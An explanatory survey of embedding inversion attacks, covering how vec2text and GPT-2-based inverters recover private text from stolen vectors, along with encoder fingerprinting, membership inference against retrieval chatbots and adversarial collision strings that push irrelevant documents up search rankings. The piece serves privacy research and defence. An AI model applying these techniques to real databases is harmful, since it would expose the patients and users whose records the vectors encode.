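# Embedding inversion attacks: recovering text from vector representations, and defences for vector databases

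## Text embeddings, vector databases and what an attacker can hold

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text. The network, called an encoder, gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so software can compare two passages by comparing their vectors. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that answer from a company's own documents use these vectors and store them in vector databases. Embedding inversion means reconstructing all or part of a text from its vector.

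Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered between 50% and 70% of the input words from several popular sentence embeddings. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, used a method called vec2text to recover 92% of one set of short passages word for word. How well these attacks work on a real database depends largely on what the attacker holds besides the vectors.

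### From text to vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, then computes a separate vector for each token, h₁ to hₙ for a text of n tokens. These vectors depend on context: "May" in "3 May" gets different numbers from "may" in "you may leave". Up to this point the representation still grows with the text. Pooling reduces it to one vector of fixed size, most simply by taking the average:

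e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

*EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recent encoder from Google. The text passes through 24 transformer layers, which yield 768 numbers per token. The encoder averages these over all tokens, then multiplies the average by one matrix that expands it to 3,072 numbers and a second that reduces it to 768. A seven-word note and a full-page letter therefore both become 768 numbers. Some encoders apply a matrix W and bias b to each token's vector h before averaging, as in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026). This gives the same result as applying them after averaging, because the average of Wh₁ + b, …, Whₙ + b equals W times the average of the h's, plus b.

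Other encoders don't use an average. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends an end marker to the text and uses the last layer's vector for that marker. Its three models produce vectors of 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared the first token's vector, the average, and the maximum in each position, and made the average its default. Averaging is still popular. Google's commercial encoder uses it, according to *Gemini Embedding* (2025), and so does GTR, an open encoder from *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (Ni, Qu and colleagues, 2021). Researchers have often chosen GTR as a target for inversion.

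*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that both common pooling methods amount to a weighted average, which smooths and dilutes the meaning of a text with many sentences. In a plain average, a one-token surname has a tenth of the weight in a ten-token text and a five-hundredth in a 500-token text. These fractions are crude, because the transformer has already spread traces of the surname into the vectors of neighbouring tokens, but they give a reason to expect short texts to be easier to recover than long ones.

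Many systems finally scale the vector to length 1 by dividing it by its own length, ‖e‖. What then matters is its direction. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. For example, the vector (3, 4) scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with (1, 0). Some databases rank by dot product or straight-line distance instead. For vectors of length 1, all three measures give the same ranking, because the dot product equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

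An encoder acquires this geometry from examples. Ni and colleagues trained GTR on about two billion question-and-answer pairs from the web and then on search data with human annotations. For a question q and its matching passage p⁺, this kind of training lowers the quantity

−log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all passages in the current batch, and τ is a small constant (0.01 in GTR). The loss falls when the matching passage moves closer to the question and the others move away. It does not reward the encoder for discarding names, dates or word choice, and training favours keeping these details when they help distinguish one passage from another.

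### Vector databases and retrieval-augmented generation

Separate vectors are attractive because they make comparing texts faster. Reimers and Gurevych give the example of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A network that processes both sentences of a pair together has to run about 50 million times, which took about 65 hours on the hardware of the day. Computing 10,000 vectors took about five seconds, and comparing them by cosine similarity took about 0.01 seconds.

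Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow for large collections, so vector databases use approximate search. The most common index is a layered graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), in which each vector is a node linked to its near neighbours. A search starts in the sparse top layer, moves to neighbours closer to the query, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer than the current node. Search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

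Much of the current demand for vector databases comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives retrieved passages along with the user's question. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in such systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. The operator first cuts documents into chunks and stores a vector for each. When a question arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector, and the database returns the nearest few chunks. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each candidate chunk together and reorders the list (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Software then pastes the chosen chunks into a template, with an instruction to answer from them, and sends the completed prompt to the language model.

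A database row holds the vector, an identifier, metadata such as a file name or date, and often the source text. Morris and colleagues describe a more cautious arrangement in which the data owner sends a hosting company only the vectors. The company returns the index numbers of the best matches, and the owner looks up the text locally. The text stays confidential only if the vectors do not reveal it.

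Many people thought it reasonable to treat embeddings as safer than the text they came from. Song and Raghunathan noted proposals to compute embeddings on the user's own device and share only the vectors with a service provider, so that private messages never left the device. They wrote that it was tempting to regard "simply a vector of real numbers" as safer than the text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, still find the assumption common, and they point out that an organisation may keep only vectors specifically to comply with a data-minimisation policy. People believe this partly because a person cannot read the numbers, but that doesn't make the vectors safe, since a program may be able to. They also believe that an encoder keeps the meaning of a text and discards its wording, which experiments can test. Bodea and colleagues found that few of the papers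 in their survey proposed any protection for the vectors themselves.

### The ladder of attacker access

Published attacks assume very different levels of access, and a recovery rate means little without knowing what the attacker had. In rough order from weakest to strongest, an attacker may have only vectors; vectors and some leaked texts paired with their vectors from the target encoder; vectors and query access to a known encoder, which lets them submit texts and see the embeddings; or enough text-vector pairs to train an inverter, a model that produces text from a vector.

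An attacker who has only the vectors can compare them, find duplicates and sort them into clusters, but can't tell what any cluster is about unless the metadata reveal it. An intruder who copies a backup or finds misconfigured cloud storage may be in this position, as may an employee of a hosting company whose customers send no text. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single copy of the index file is enough, and that taking it directly from storage triggers none of the audit logs on the database's query interface.

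However, not knowing the encoder is only a weak obstacle for an attacker. The number of dimensions in a vector narrows the choice, and public documentation often names the model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that a search system's behaviour can also reveal the encoder. The attacker sees only which documents the system returns, not the vectors. They run each query through every candidate encoder and rule out those that retrieve a different set of documents. With 13 candidates and three documents returned per query, 1,249 of 7,433 machine-written questions separated the encoders, as did all eleven random-letter strings tested. The method needs a public document collection and a list of candidates that includes the right encoder.

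With leaked pairs, an attacker knows the text behind some of the vectors. An insider may have permission to read some of the documents and, because database rights are too broad, all of the vectors. A customer with files in a shared index can match those files to their rows if the service exposes the vectors. The attacker can use such pairs to try to learn a map from the target encoder's vector space to that of an encoder on the attacker's own machine, which is called alignment. Raelijohn and colleagues compared six inversion attacks, all of which required either leaked pairs or access to the encoder.

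An attacker with query access to the encoder φ can check guesses against a stolen vector e. Inversion then becomes a search for the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e). Morris and colleagues treat a value of exactly 1 as confirmation, reasoning that two different texts almost never share a vector. The attacker can also search the stolen database as its owner does, for example by embedding the phrase "cancer diagnosis" and looking at the nearest rows.

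This kind of access is easy to get. Anyone with an account can query a commercial encoder, and anyone can download GTR, EmbeddingGemma or Qwen3 Embedding. Downloading a model also gives access to its weights. Song and Raghunathan call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access through an interface. Another customer of the same hosting service will often already have the encoder and need only the other tenants' vectors, which a permissions fault could expose.

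An attacker with query access mainly needs money and time to collect enough pairs of texts and embeddings to train an inverter. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each at $35, at 2023 prices. Elaasar and Lopes used about 8.8 million web passages, and training against one OpenAI encoder took roughly 61 hours on five graphics processors. A hosting provider or a moderately funded intruder can afford that, and the resulting inverter works on any number of vectors from the same encoder. Trained inverters are already available for some encoders, which removes this expense. Chakraborttii and colleagues downloaded one for GTR and used it unchanged. Rate limits on the encoder's interface slow down an attacker who still has to collect pairs, but they do not affect someone who has a copy of the weights.

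### Inversion, attribute inference and membership inference

Attribute inference predicts a property of the text or its author, such as the writer's identity or sex, without needing to reconstruct the words, which is the goal of inversion. The attacker trains a classifier on vectors with known labels and applies it to the stolen ones. Song and Raghunathan used this method to identify authors with only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. Across hundreds of authors, their classifier did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style. A defence that scrambles wording but preserves topics and style may therefore stop inversion but do little against attribute inference.

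Membership inference means determining whether a particular text belongs to a collection. For Song and Raghunathan, the collection was the encoder's training data, and they found a moderate leak, with attacks doing about 30% better than random guessing. In work on retrieval-augmented generation, the collection is usually the database. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, paste the suspected passage into the chat and ask a yes-or-no question about whether it appears in the context. The passage's wording makes the system retrieve it if it is in the database, and the language model's answer then reveals whether it is there. Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask roughly 30 ordinary-looking questions that only the target document would answer, at a cost of less than two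 cents per document.

These last two attackers never see a vector. They have only the access of an ordinary chatbot user, which is less than any attacker on the ladder has. They also need to already have the text or suspect what it says. Someone who holds the vectors and can query the encoder can test for membership much more simply, by embedding the suspected passage and looking for an identical row. This works as long as the attacker splits the text into chunks in the same places as the owner did.

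### How studies score a reconstruction

Exact match is the share of texts that an inverter reproduces word for word. If a hospital stores the vector of "Anna Berg was admitted on 3 May" and the inverter returns "Anna Berg was admitted on 5 May", that text scores 0. Matching rules differ slightly between papers, and Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

Token F1 measures the overlap of words or word pieces and ignores their order. Precision P is the share of the reconstruction's words that occur in the original, and recall R is the share of the original's words that occur in the reconstruction. Token F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Both P and R are 6/7 here, so token F1 is also 6/7, or about 0.86.

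BLEU and ROUGE-L take word order into account. BLEU measures the share of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the reconstruction that also occur in the original. In the example, these shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and their geometric mean is 0.64. BLEU lowers the score if the reconstruction is shorter than the original. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example, that series has six words, which again gives a score of 0.86. Some studies report all these scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

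Other reconstructions of the same sentence would score as follows, counting whole words and ignoring capitals.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg was admitted on 5 May | 0 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.86 | The right patient, the wrong day |
| Anna Holm was admitted on 3 May | 0 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.86 | The right day, the wrong patient |
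| May 3 on admitted was Berg Anna | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | Everything |
| On 3 May the hospital took in Anna Berg | 0 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.38 | Everything |

The first two rows have identical scores, but only one exposes Anna Berg as a patient. The paraphrase in the last row exposes her completely, yet it has the lowest token F1 of the four. Exact match, token F1 and the scores that account for word order all fail to measure harm because they give a surname and a preposition equal weight.

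Text scores and the recovery of personal details also diverge in real results. Morris and colleagues tested clinical notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names. They reproduced 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of the full names. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered every patient's age and gender from a set of synthetic medical records with a ROUGE-L of only 0.29, although guessing would get gender right about half the time. Counts of recovered names, dates or diagnoses measure the harm more closely, but not every study reports them. Elaasar and Lopes, for example, report four text scores but none of these counts.

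Two further scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words in the two texts, so a paraphrase can score well. But unrelated texts can also score well above zero. Chakraborttii and colleagues obtained 0.61 for pairs of unrelated Wikipedia phrases, against 0.86 for their reconstructions. Cosine similarity measures how close the vector of the reconstructed text is to the stolen vector. In one test by Morris and colleagues, a simple inverter averaged 0.91 on this measure without reconstructing any passage exactly.

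A defence must also keep search usable, which researchers measure with retrieval scores. Recall@k is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first k results. MRR@10 averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document across queries, counting 0 if none is in the top ten. The most common choice is nDCG@10, in which a relevant document at rank i contributes 1/log₂(i + 1). The sum over the first ten results is divided by the best possible sum, which gives a score between 0 and 1. If a query has only one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0 when it ranks eleventh. Scores vary greatly by task. The smallest GTR model reaches 0.88 on matching duplicate questions from Quora and 0.15 on a collection of scientific papers. The loss in search quality from a defence is therefore the drop in nDCG@10 for the same encoder on the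 same tasks.

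## What theory says about how much text a vector holds

An inverter can recover only what the encoder has left in the vector. A vector has a fixed size in bits, which sets an upper limit on how much text it can hold. This limit does not show how much text real encoders store, or whether anyone can recover it.

### Counting bits

A vector of 768 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 768 × 32 = 24,576 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so 32 tokens need at most about 480 bits and 128 tokens about 1,920. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, write the limit on the number of tokens L as

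L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

where d is the number of entries in the vector, b the bits per entry and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Many databases save memory by storing each entry in fewer bits, which lowers the limit.

| Bits per number | Bits in the vector | Most tokens that fit | Share of the bits that 32 tokens need | Share that 128 tokens need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24,576 | 1,642 | 2% | 8% |
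| 8 | 6,144 | 410 | 8% | 31% |
| 1 | 768 | 51 | 62% | 249% |

A 32-token passage fits even at one bit per number. A 128-token passage would have only 6 bits per token, which is too few for an arbitrary string but might be enough for ordinary English, because English is predictable and a good language model can usually encode it in fewer.

Capacity is only an upper bound. An encoder that returned the same 768 numbers for every text would also have 24,576 bits, and nobody could recover a word from them. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026), which deals with language models split across several computers, therefore uses mutual information, the number of bits that an observed signal A actually gives about a text x. If all N possible texts are equally likely, then

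chance of exact reconstruction ≤ (I(x; A) + 1) / log₂ N

An attacker who gets 100 bits of information about a random 32-token text has at most a 21% chance of recovering it. Real texts are not equally likely, so a smaller leak can be enough. For example, an attacker who knows that a record is one of 1,000 standard sentences needs only 10 bits to identify it.

Kuratov and colleagues also tested how much text a vector can hold in practice. For each text, they adjusted one input vector until an unmodified language model reproduced the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens of a novel and 792 tokens of random words, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the model decoding the vector limits this capacity. The researchers tuned each vector for a particular model instead of producing it with an encoder.

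Encoders trained for purposes other than preserving their input keep much less that a decoder can use. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token texts from a single vector. The better of two designs recovered 92% of the tokens when the encoder was trained only to preserve its input. The same design recovered about 5.5% when the encoder was trained to predict the next word or to retrieve documents, barely more than the 4.7% for an untrained network. Recovery was higher for short texts, at 35% to 40% of the tokens in 16-token texts encoded by three ready-made models. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token texts from one internal vector of a language model. These figures are lower bounds on what the vectors contain, since a better decoder might recover more. The decoders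 also worked from the vector alone, without testing their output against the encoder.

### Checking guesses

An encoder is a public function with no secret key. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, it gives the same text the same vector no matter who runs it, so an attacker needs only query access to check guesses against a stolen vector.

Unsalted password hashes have the same weakness. A hash function turns a password into a string that nobody can directly reverse, but a thief can hash a list of common passwords and look for matches. Careful websites add a salt, a random string that differs for each account, so the thief has to repeat the work for each one. Embeddings have no salt, so an attacker can embed a list of guesses once and compare it with every row of every database that uses the same encoder.

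Suppose a stolen vector encodes "Anna Berg was admitted on 3 May" and the attacker knows the hospital's standard wording. With 5,000 possible names and 365 dates, there are about 1.8 million candidate sentences. Embedding all of them costs less than $2, assuming about ten tokens per sentence and the 2023 price of $0.0001 per thousand tokens that Morris and colleagues give for OpenAI's encoder.

Another reason embeddings are easier to attack than password hashes is that the attacker can often tell when a guess is close. Changing one letter of a password changes the whole hash, but an encoder usually gives a nearly correct guess a vector near the target. The attacker could try all 5,000 names with an arbitrary date, keep the name with the highest similarity, and then try the 365 dates. If the right name scores highest despite the wrong date, this takes 5,365 guesses.

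Trying every possible text is infeasible without such a template, because there are about 2⁴⁷⁹ strings of 32 tokens. Inversion attacks instead use a language model to propose plausible texts and choose between them by similarity score. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the target sentence described Nabo Gass, a German artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town, and its cosine similarity was 0.85. The second guess had the right year and scored 0.99, and the fourth matched the target exactly.

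A second version of vec2text, trained to revise its guesses without embedding them, reproduced 4.2% of the texts exactly after 50 rounds, against 52.0% for the version with feedback. Feedback probably explains part of the gap between vec2text and Badger's decoders, although the encoders and texts also differed. Five of the six attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues compared query the encoder, either to collect training pairs or to check guesses.

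### Collisions between different texts

A matching vector confirms a guess only if no other plausible text has the same vector. At least two strings of 1,643 tokens must share a vector, because there are more such strings than vectors of 24,576 bits. If each number in the vector is stored in one bit, the same is true of strings of 52 tokens or more. But almost all of these strings are gibberish, so this counting argument does not show that ordinary texts share vectors.

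Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, constructed unrelated texts that a model rated as similar. Their method replaces each word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so that the text can be adjusted gradually to raise the similarity score. It then searches for real words that keep the score high, and repeats both steps until the score stops improving. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, it produced a string beginning "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad", which the model rated as a paraphrase of the question with at least 99% confidence. Inserting such strings into irrelevant documents raised their median search rank from 1,000 to around 10. A variant used a language model to keep the text fluent, and its output ranked first in 86% of trials on choosing a reply in a conversation.

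These results show that a high similarity score does not guarantee a similar meaning. The constructed texts only had to score well, not reproduce a vector exactly, so the results do not refute Morris and colleagues' assumption that a cosine of exactly 1 identifies the text. The method also requires the model's weights and a deliberate search, so the results give little indication of how often collisions occur by accident.

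Morris and colleagues found no evidence that collisions hindered vec2text. Among 1,000 reconstructions, very few combined a high cosine similarity with a low BLEU score. They suggest either that collisions do not exist or that the inverter learns to avoid them. The second explanation is plausible for a model trained on ordinary text. Attacks that search directly for high similarity can return the wrong text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) tested one on vectors with added noise. Its output reached cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.96 but a BLEU score of only about 0.01, so a similarity of 0.9 is weak evidence that the wording is right.

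Averaging token vectors can also cause collisions. In one dimension, for example, the pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1) both average to 1. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure this loss for two texts as

(1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

d_μ is the distance between the two averages, and d_Σ measures how differently the token vectors spread around them. Both range from 0 to 1, so the score is high when the averages agree but the spreads differ. Across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the general-purpose model BERT averaged 0.396. Two search encoders built from it, E5 and GTE, averaged 0.029 and 0.018. Seven of the eight fine-tuned encoders scored lower than the models they came from. Hara and colleagues attribute this to token vectors that lie close together within each text, which leaves little spread for averaging to discard. They paired texts at random, so the test does not cover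 sentences that differ only in a name or a date, which an attacker most needs to tell apart.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* proves that, under idealised pooling, the vector of a text moves further from the vectors of its sentences as their meanings diverge. Tests on ten-sentence texts showed the same pattern. An attacker who checks guesses against a vector will therefore see a weaker signal after correctly guessing one sentence of a long text on several topics than after correctly guessing a whole short note.

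### Are language models invertible?

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this is almost surely true of decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right models behind most chatbots. Their theorem concerns the final layer's vector r for the last token of a prompt. For trained weights θ and any two prompts s and s′, with probability 1,

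s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also requires initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, network components that are real-analytic (a strict form of smoothness), and training by a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a square. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the prompts. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. This remains true after training, which cannot map a region with volume onto a set with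 none. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

They also compared the vectors of 100,000 real prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model, where a collision meant two vectors less than 0.000001 apart. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.62 apart.

The recovery algorithm SIPIT uses the fact that a left-to-right model computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. The algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed first vector, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 32-token text takes at most about a million trials. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from the small language model GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026)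 used a different search on GPT-2's last layer. It recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its errors involved common function words.

Both methods need a separate vector for every token, but a vector database stores one vector for the whole text. Nikolaou and colleagues write that the text can in principle be recovered from the final vector alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work. Their theorem does not cover encoders that average token vectors, such as GTR, though a similar proof may be possible. SIPIT would not work on GTR even with all the token vectors, because each vector depends on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Qwen3 Embedding is closer to the theorem because it uses the vector of a final marker, but it also keeps only one vector per text.

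The theorem also assumes infinitely precise numbers and guarantees only that two vectors differ, however slightly, so rounding could make them identical. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the theorem to every layer and then rounded the internal vectors of Llama 3 and Qwen models. There were no collisions at full precision or 8 bits, but a small number appeared at 4 bits. The most similar prompts also became harder to separate as they grew longer. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the models' weights, whereas a database rounds the vectors.

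An injective model gives every text its own vector, so a defender cannot argue that the information is necessarily gone. Recovering the text may still take too much computation. Good hash functions, for example, almost never collide in practice, but people can reverse them only by guessing. Badger points out that nearly any model gives unique outputs on a finite collection of texts, and so counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation.

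### Search against secrecy

A search engine ranking results and an attacker checking a guess at the stored text both compute the cosine similarity between a newly embedded text and a stored vector. A defence that destroys these similarities for everyone therefore breaks search, but one that preserves them for everyone still lets an attacker use them to guide guesses.

Noise makes the similarities less accurate for both the owner and the attacker. *SHARD* (2026) describes how mild noise leaves most neighbours in place, while stronger noise ruins the ranking long before it gives useful privacy. Chakraborttii and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own tests.

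The alternative is to restrict who can compute the similarities. Suppose the owner multiplies every stored vector and every query by a secret rotation matrix R. Since (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v, search results stay the same, and an attacker without R can no longer check a guess directly. But the distances between stored vectors also stay the same, so duplicates and clusters remain visible. An attacker with 768 leaked pairs whose vectors are linearly independent can find R by solving linear equations.

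Search needs the distances from a query to the stored vectors, but not all the distances between stored vectors. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) therefore proposes an encryption scheme that scrambles the order of distances between stored vectors. This makes a stolen copy harder to cluster, but it conflicts with graph indexes such as HNSW, whose links reveal which vectors are close. Someone who can submit queries through the owner's system can still learn which stored texts are nearest to a guess.

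## Experiments with inverters trained on the target encoder

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers trained a series of inverters on texts paired with their vectors from the encoder under attack. The earliest recovered individual words, and by 2023 the best reproduced most short passages word for word. Because the researchers had the original texts, they could measure exactly how much each inverter recovered. The results show what an attacker with the same access could recover from similar texts, but not how many attackers have that access or how well the inverters would work on texts much longer than those tested.

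### Recovering words without their order

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the set of words in a sentence, but not their order. Their targets were 100,000 sentences from a large collection of books. To model an attacker with query access, they trained a network on another 200,000 sentences from the same collection and their vectors.

One version of the network predicted separately for each word in the vocabulary whether the sentence contained it. On ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, 96% of the words it predicted were correct, but it recovered only 49% of the words in the sentences. Another version predicted one word at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. Of the words it predicted, 77% were correct, and it recovered 72% of the words in the sentences, for a token F1 of 0.74. On three other encoders, its token F1 was between 0.55 and 0.63. Training on 800,000 Wikipedia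 sentences instead of book sentences lowered these scores by only 0.02 to 0.05, so an attacker did not need text that resembled the target's.

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can adjust a guess directly. Song and Raghunathan represented each word of the guess as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then changed the weights step by step to bring the guess's vector closer to the target. This gave a token F1 of 0.57 on a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, but only 0.01 on BERT. Their solution was to learn a linear map M from BERT's output vector e to the plain average of the word vectors that BERT starts from. They then looked for non-negative weights z, one for each word in the vocabulary, that minimise

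‖Vᵀz − Me‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The matrix V holds the word vectors. The first term favours words whose vectors add up to the estimated average, and the second keeps the number of words small. Token F1 on BERT rose to 0.50. However, the network trained with query access alone reached 0.60 on BERT and did better on three of the four encoders, so keeping an encoder's weights secret offered little protection.

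An encoder's training also affected how much its vectors revealed about authors. Song and Raghunathan trained two encoders to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. Neighbouring sentences in a book usually have the same author, so this training also made the vectors of each author's sentences more similar. Both encoders revealed authorship more clearly than two others trained on different tasks.

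Song and Raghunathan contrast their attack with concurrent research that relied on known patterns in the text. In that research, classifiers trained on randomly generated Chinese identity numbers recovered the full birth date for 49% of 1,000 test numbers from one encoder's vectors, and for 6% from another's. Other classifiers used BERT's vectors to detect keywords, such as a particular body part in a medical description. They were over 99% accurate when trained on similar descriptions, and still averaged over 75% when trained on restaurant reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker who only wants to know whether a record mentions a particular condition may therefore not need to reconstruct the record.

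### Generating whole sentences

A set of words can leave the meaning open, since "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" contain the same three. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, therefore trained a language model to write out the sentence. A model such as GPT-2 normally takes in a sequence of token vectors and predicts the next token. Li and colleagues put the stolen vector e at the front of that sequence, after one network layer had changed it to the size GPT-2 expects. Training lowers the quantity

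−Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | e, w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where w₀, w₁ and so on are the tokens of the true sentence. During an attack, GPT-2 receives only the vector and writes one token after another until it produces an end marker. It makes no further queries to the encoder. Training took about seven hours on two consumer graphics cards.

Li and colleagues tested the method on five encoders, using casual conversations averaging 12 words per sentence and Wikipedia-based text averaging 18. On the conversations, its token F1 was between 0.53 and 0.63, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for Song and Raghunathan's one-word-at-a-time network. GPT-2 recovered 28% to 56% of the named entities in the conversations, such as people and places, while the older methods recovered less than 1%. The older methods mostly produced punctuation and common words such as "I", "a" and "to".

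This makes the 2020 results look less serious than their F1 scores suggest, because an attacker gains little from knowing that a sentence contains "the". But the comparison put the older network at some disadvantage. Li and colleagues retrained it themselves and limited it to predicting ten words per sentence, fewer than the average sentence in either dataset contained.

Casual conversation is predictable, so a language model might score well without learning much from the vector. To check this, Li and colleagues gave another GPT-2 the preceding conversation and the first token of the sentence, but no vector. Its ROUGE-L was 0.22, against 0.56 to 0.65 for the models that received the vector, so most of those models' overlap with the original sentences came from the vector.

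Exact reconstruction was still uncommon. Ignoring punctuation, the attack reproduced roughly 10% of the conversational sentences and no more than 1% of the Wikipedia-based ones. For a question about the population of Fresno in 2010, nine of ten attempts across encoders and settings recovered the year, but seven missed the city. The attack also did poorly with little training data. When trained on about 67,000 sentences from film reviews, GPT-2 mostly repeated common words, and its token F1 was 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the older network. On one encoder, a larger language model with 1.3 billion parameters reproduced 24% of the conversational sentences exactly, compared with 19% for the 345-million-parameter GPT-2.

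### How vec2text works

GPT-2 generates the sentence once, without checking whether its embedding matches the stolen vector. Morris and colleagues added that check in vec2text, which searches for the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e), where φ is the encoder and e is the stolen vector. One trained model generates an initial text, and a second trained model, called the corrector, repeatedly improves it.

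Both models start from T5, a transformer that takes in one text and writes another, and each has about 235 million parameters. T5 expects a sequence of vectors as input, so a small network first turns the single vector e into 16 vectors of the right size:

EmbToSeq(e) = W₂ σ(W₁e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The first model then generates a text, x⁽⁰⁾, from these 16 vectors. Up to this point, the method resembles that of Li and colleagues.

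Next, the attacker submits the guess to the encoder and gets its vector, ê = φ(x⁽⁰⁾). The corrector receives four inputs:

- the target vector e
- the vector of the guess, ê
- the difference between them, e − ê
- the text of the guess

A separate small network turns each of the three vectors into 16 input positions, so with a 32-token guess the corrector's input has 48 + 32 = 80 positions. The difference e − ê gives the direction in which the guess's vector needs to move, and the corrector has learned in training which changes in wording move it that way. The corrector generates a complete new text, x⁽¹⁾, which can differ from the guess in length and word order. The attacker then embeds x⁽¹⁾ and runs the corrector again.

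Morris and colleagues ran the first model on the training texts, embedded its guesses, and trained the corrector to produce the true text from each guess. Training covered only one correction per text, but the corrector can make 50 in a row during an attack. This works because the training guesses ranged from poor to nearly perfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, so they included guesses like those the corrector receives in later rounds.

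The table gives vec2text's successive guesses for the sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The fourth matches the original.

| Round | Date in the guess | Town in the guess | Other errors | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Calls him only "an artist" | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Adds "b." before the date | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Lacks the comma after "August" | 0.99 |
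| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | None | 1.00 |

The third guess contains every fact, and the fourth only adds a comma. The second guess has the wrong day and town, but its similarity rounds to the same value as the third's, so an attacker who needs a reliable date has to keep refining the guess until the match is almost perfect.

When Vec2text refines only one guess at a time, it can reach a point where the corrector's next rewrite brings no improvement. It can therefore use beam search, which keeps several guesses at once. With a beam of width b, the corrector proposes b rewrites for each of the b current guesses. The attacker embeds all b² candidates and keeps the b different texts whose embeddings are closest to the target.

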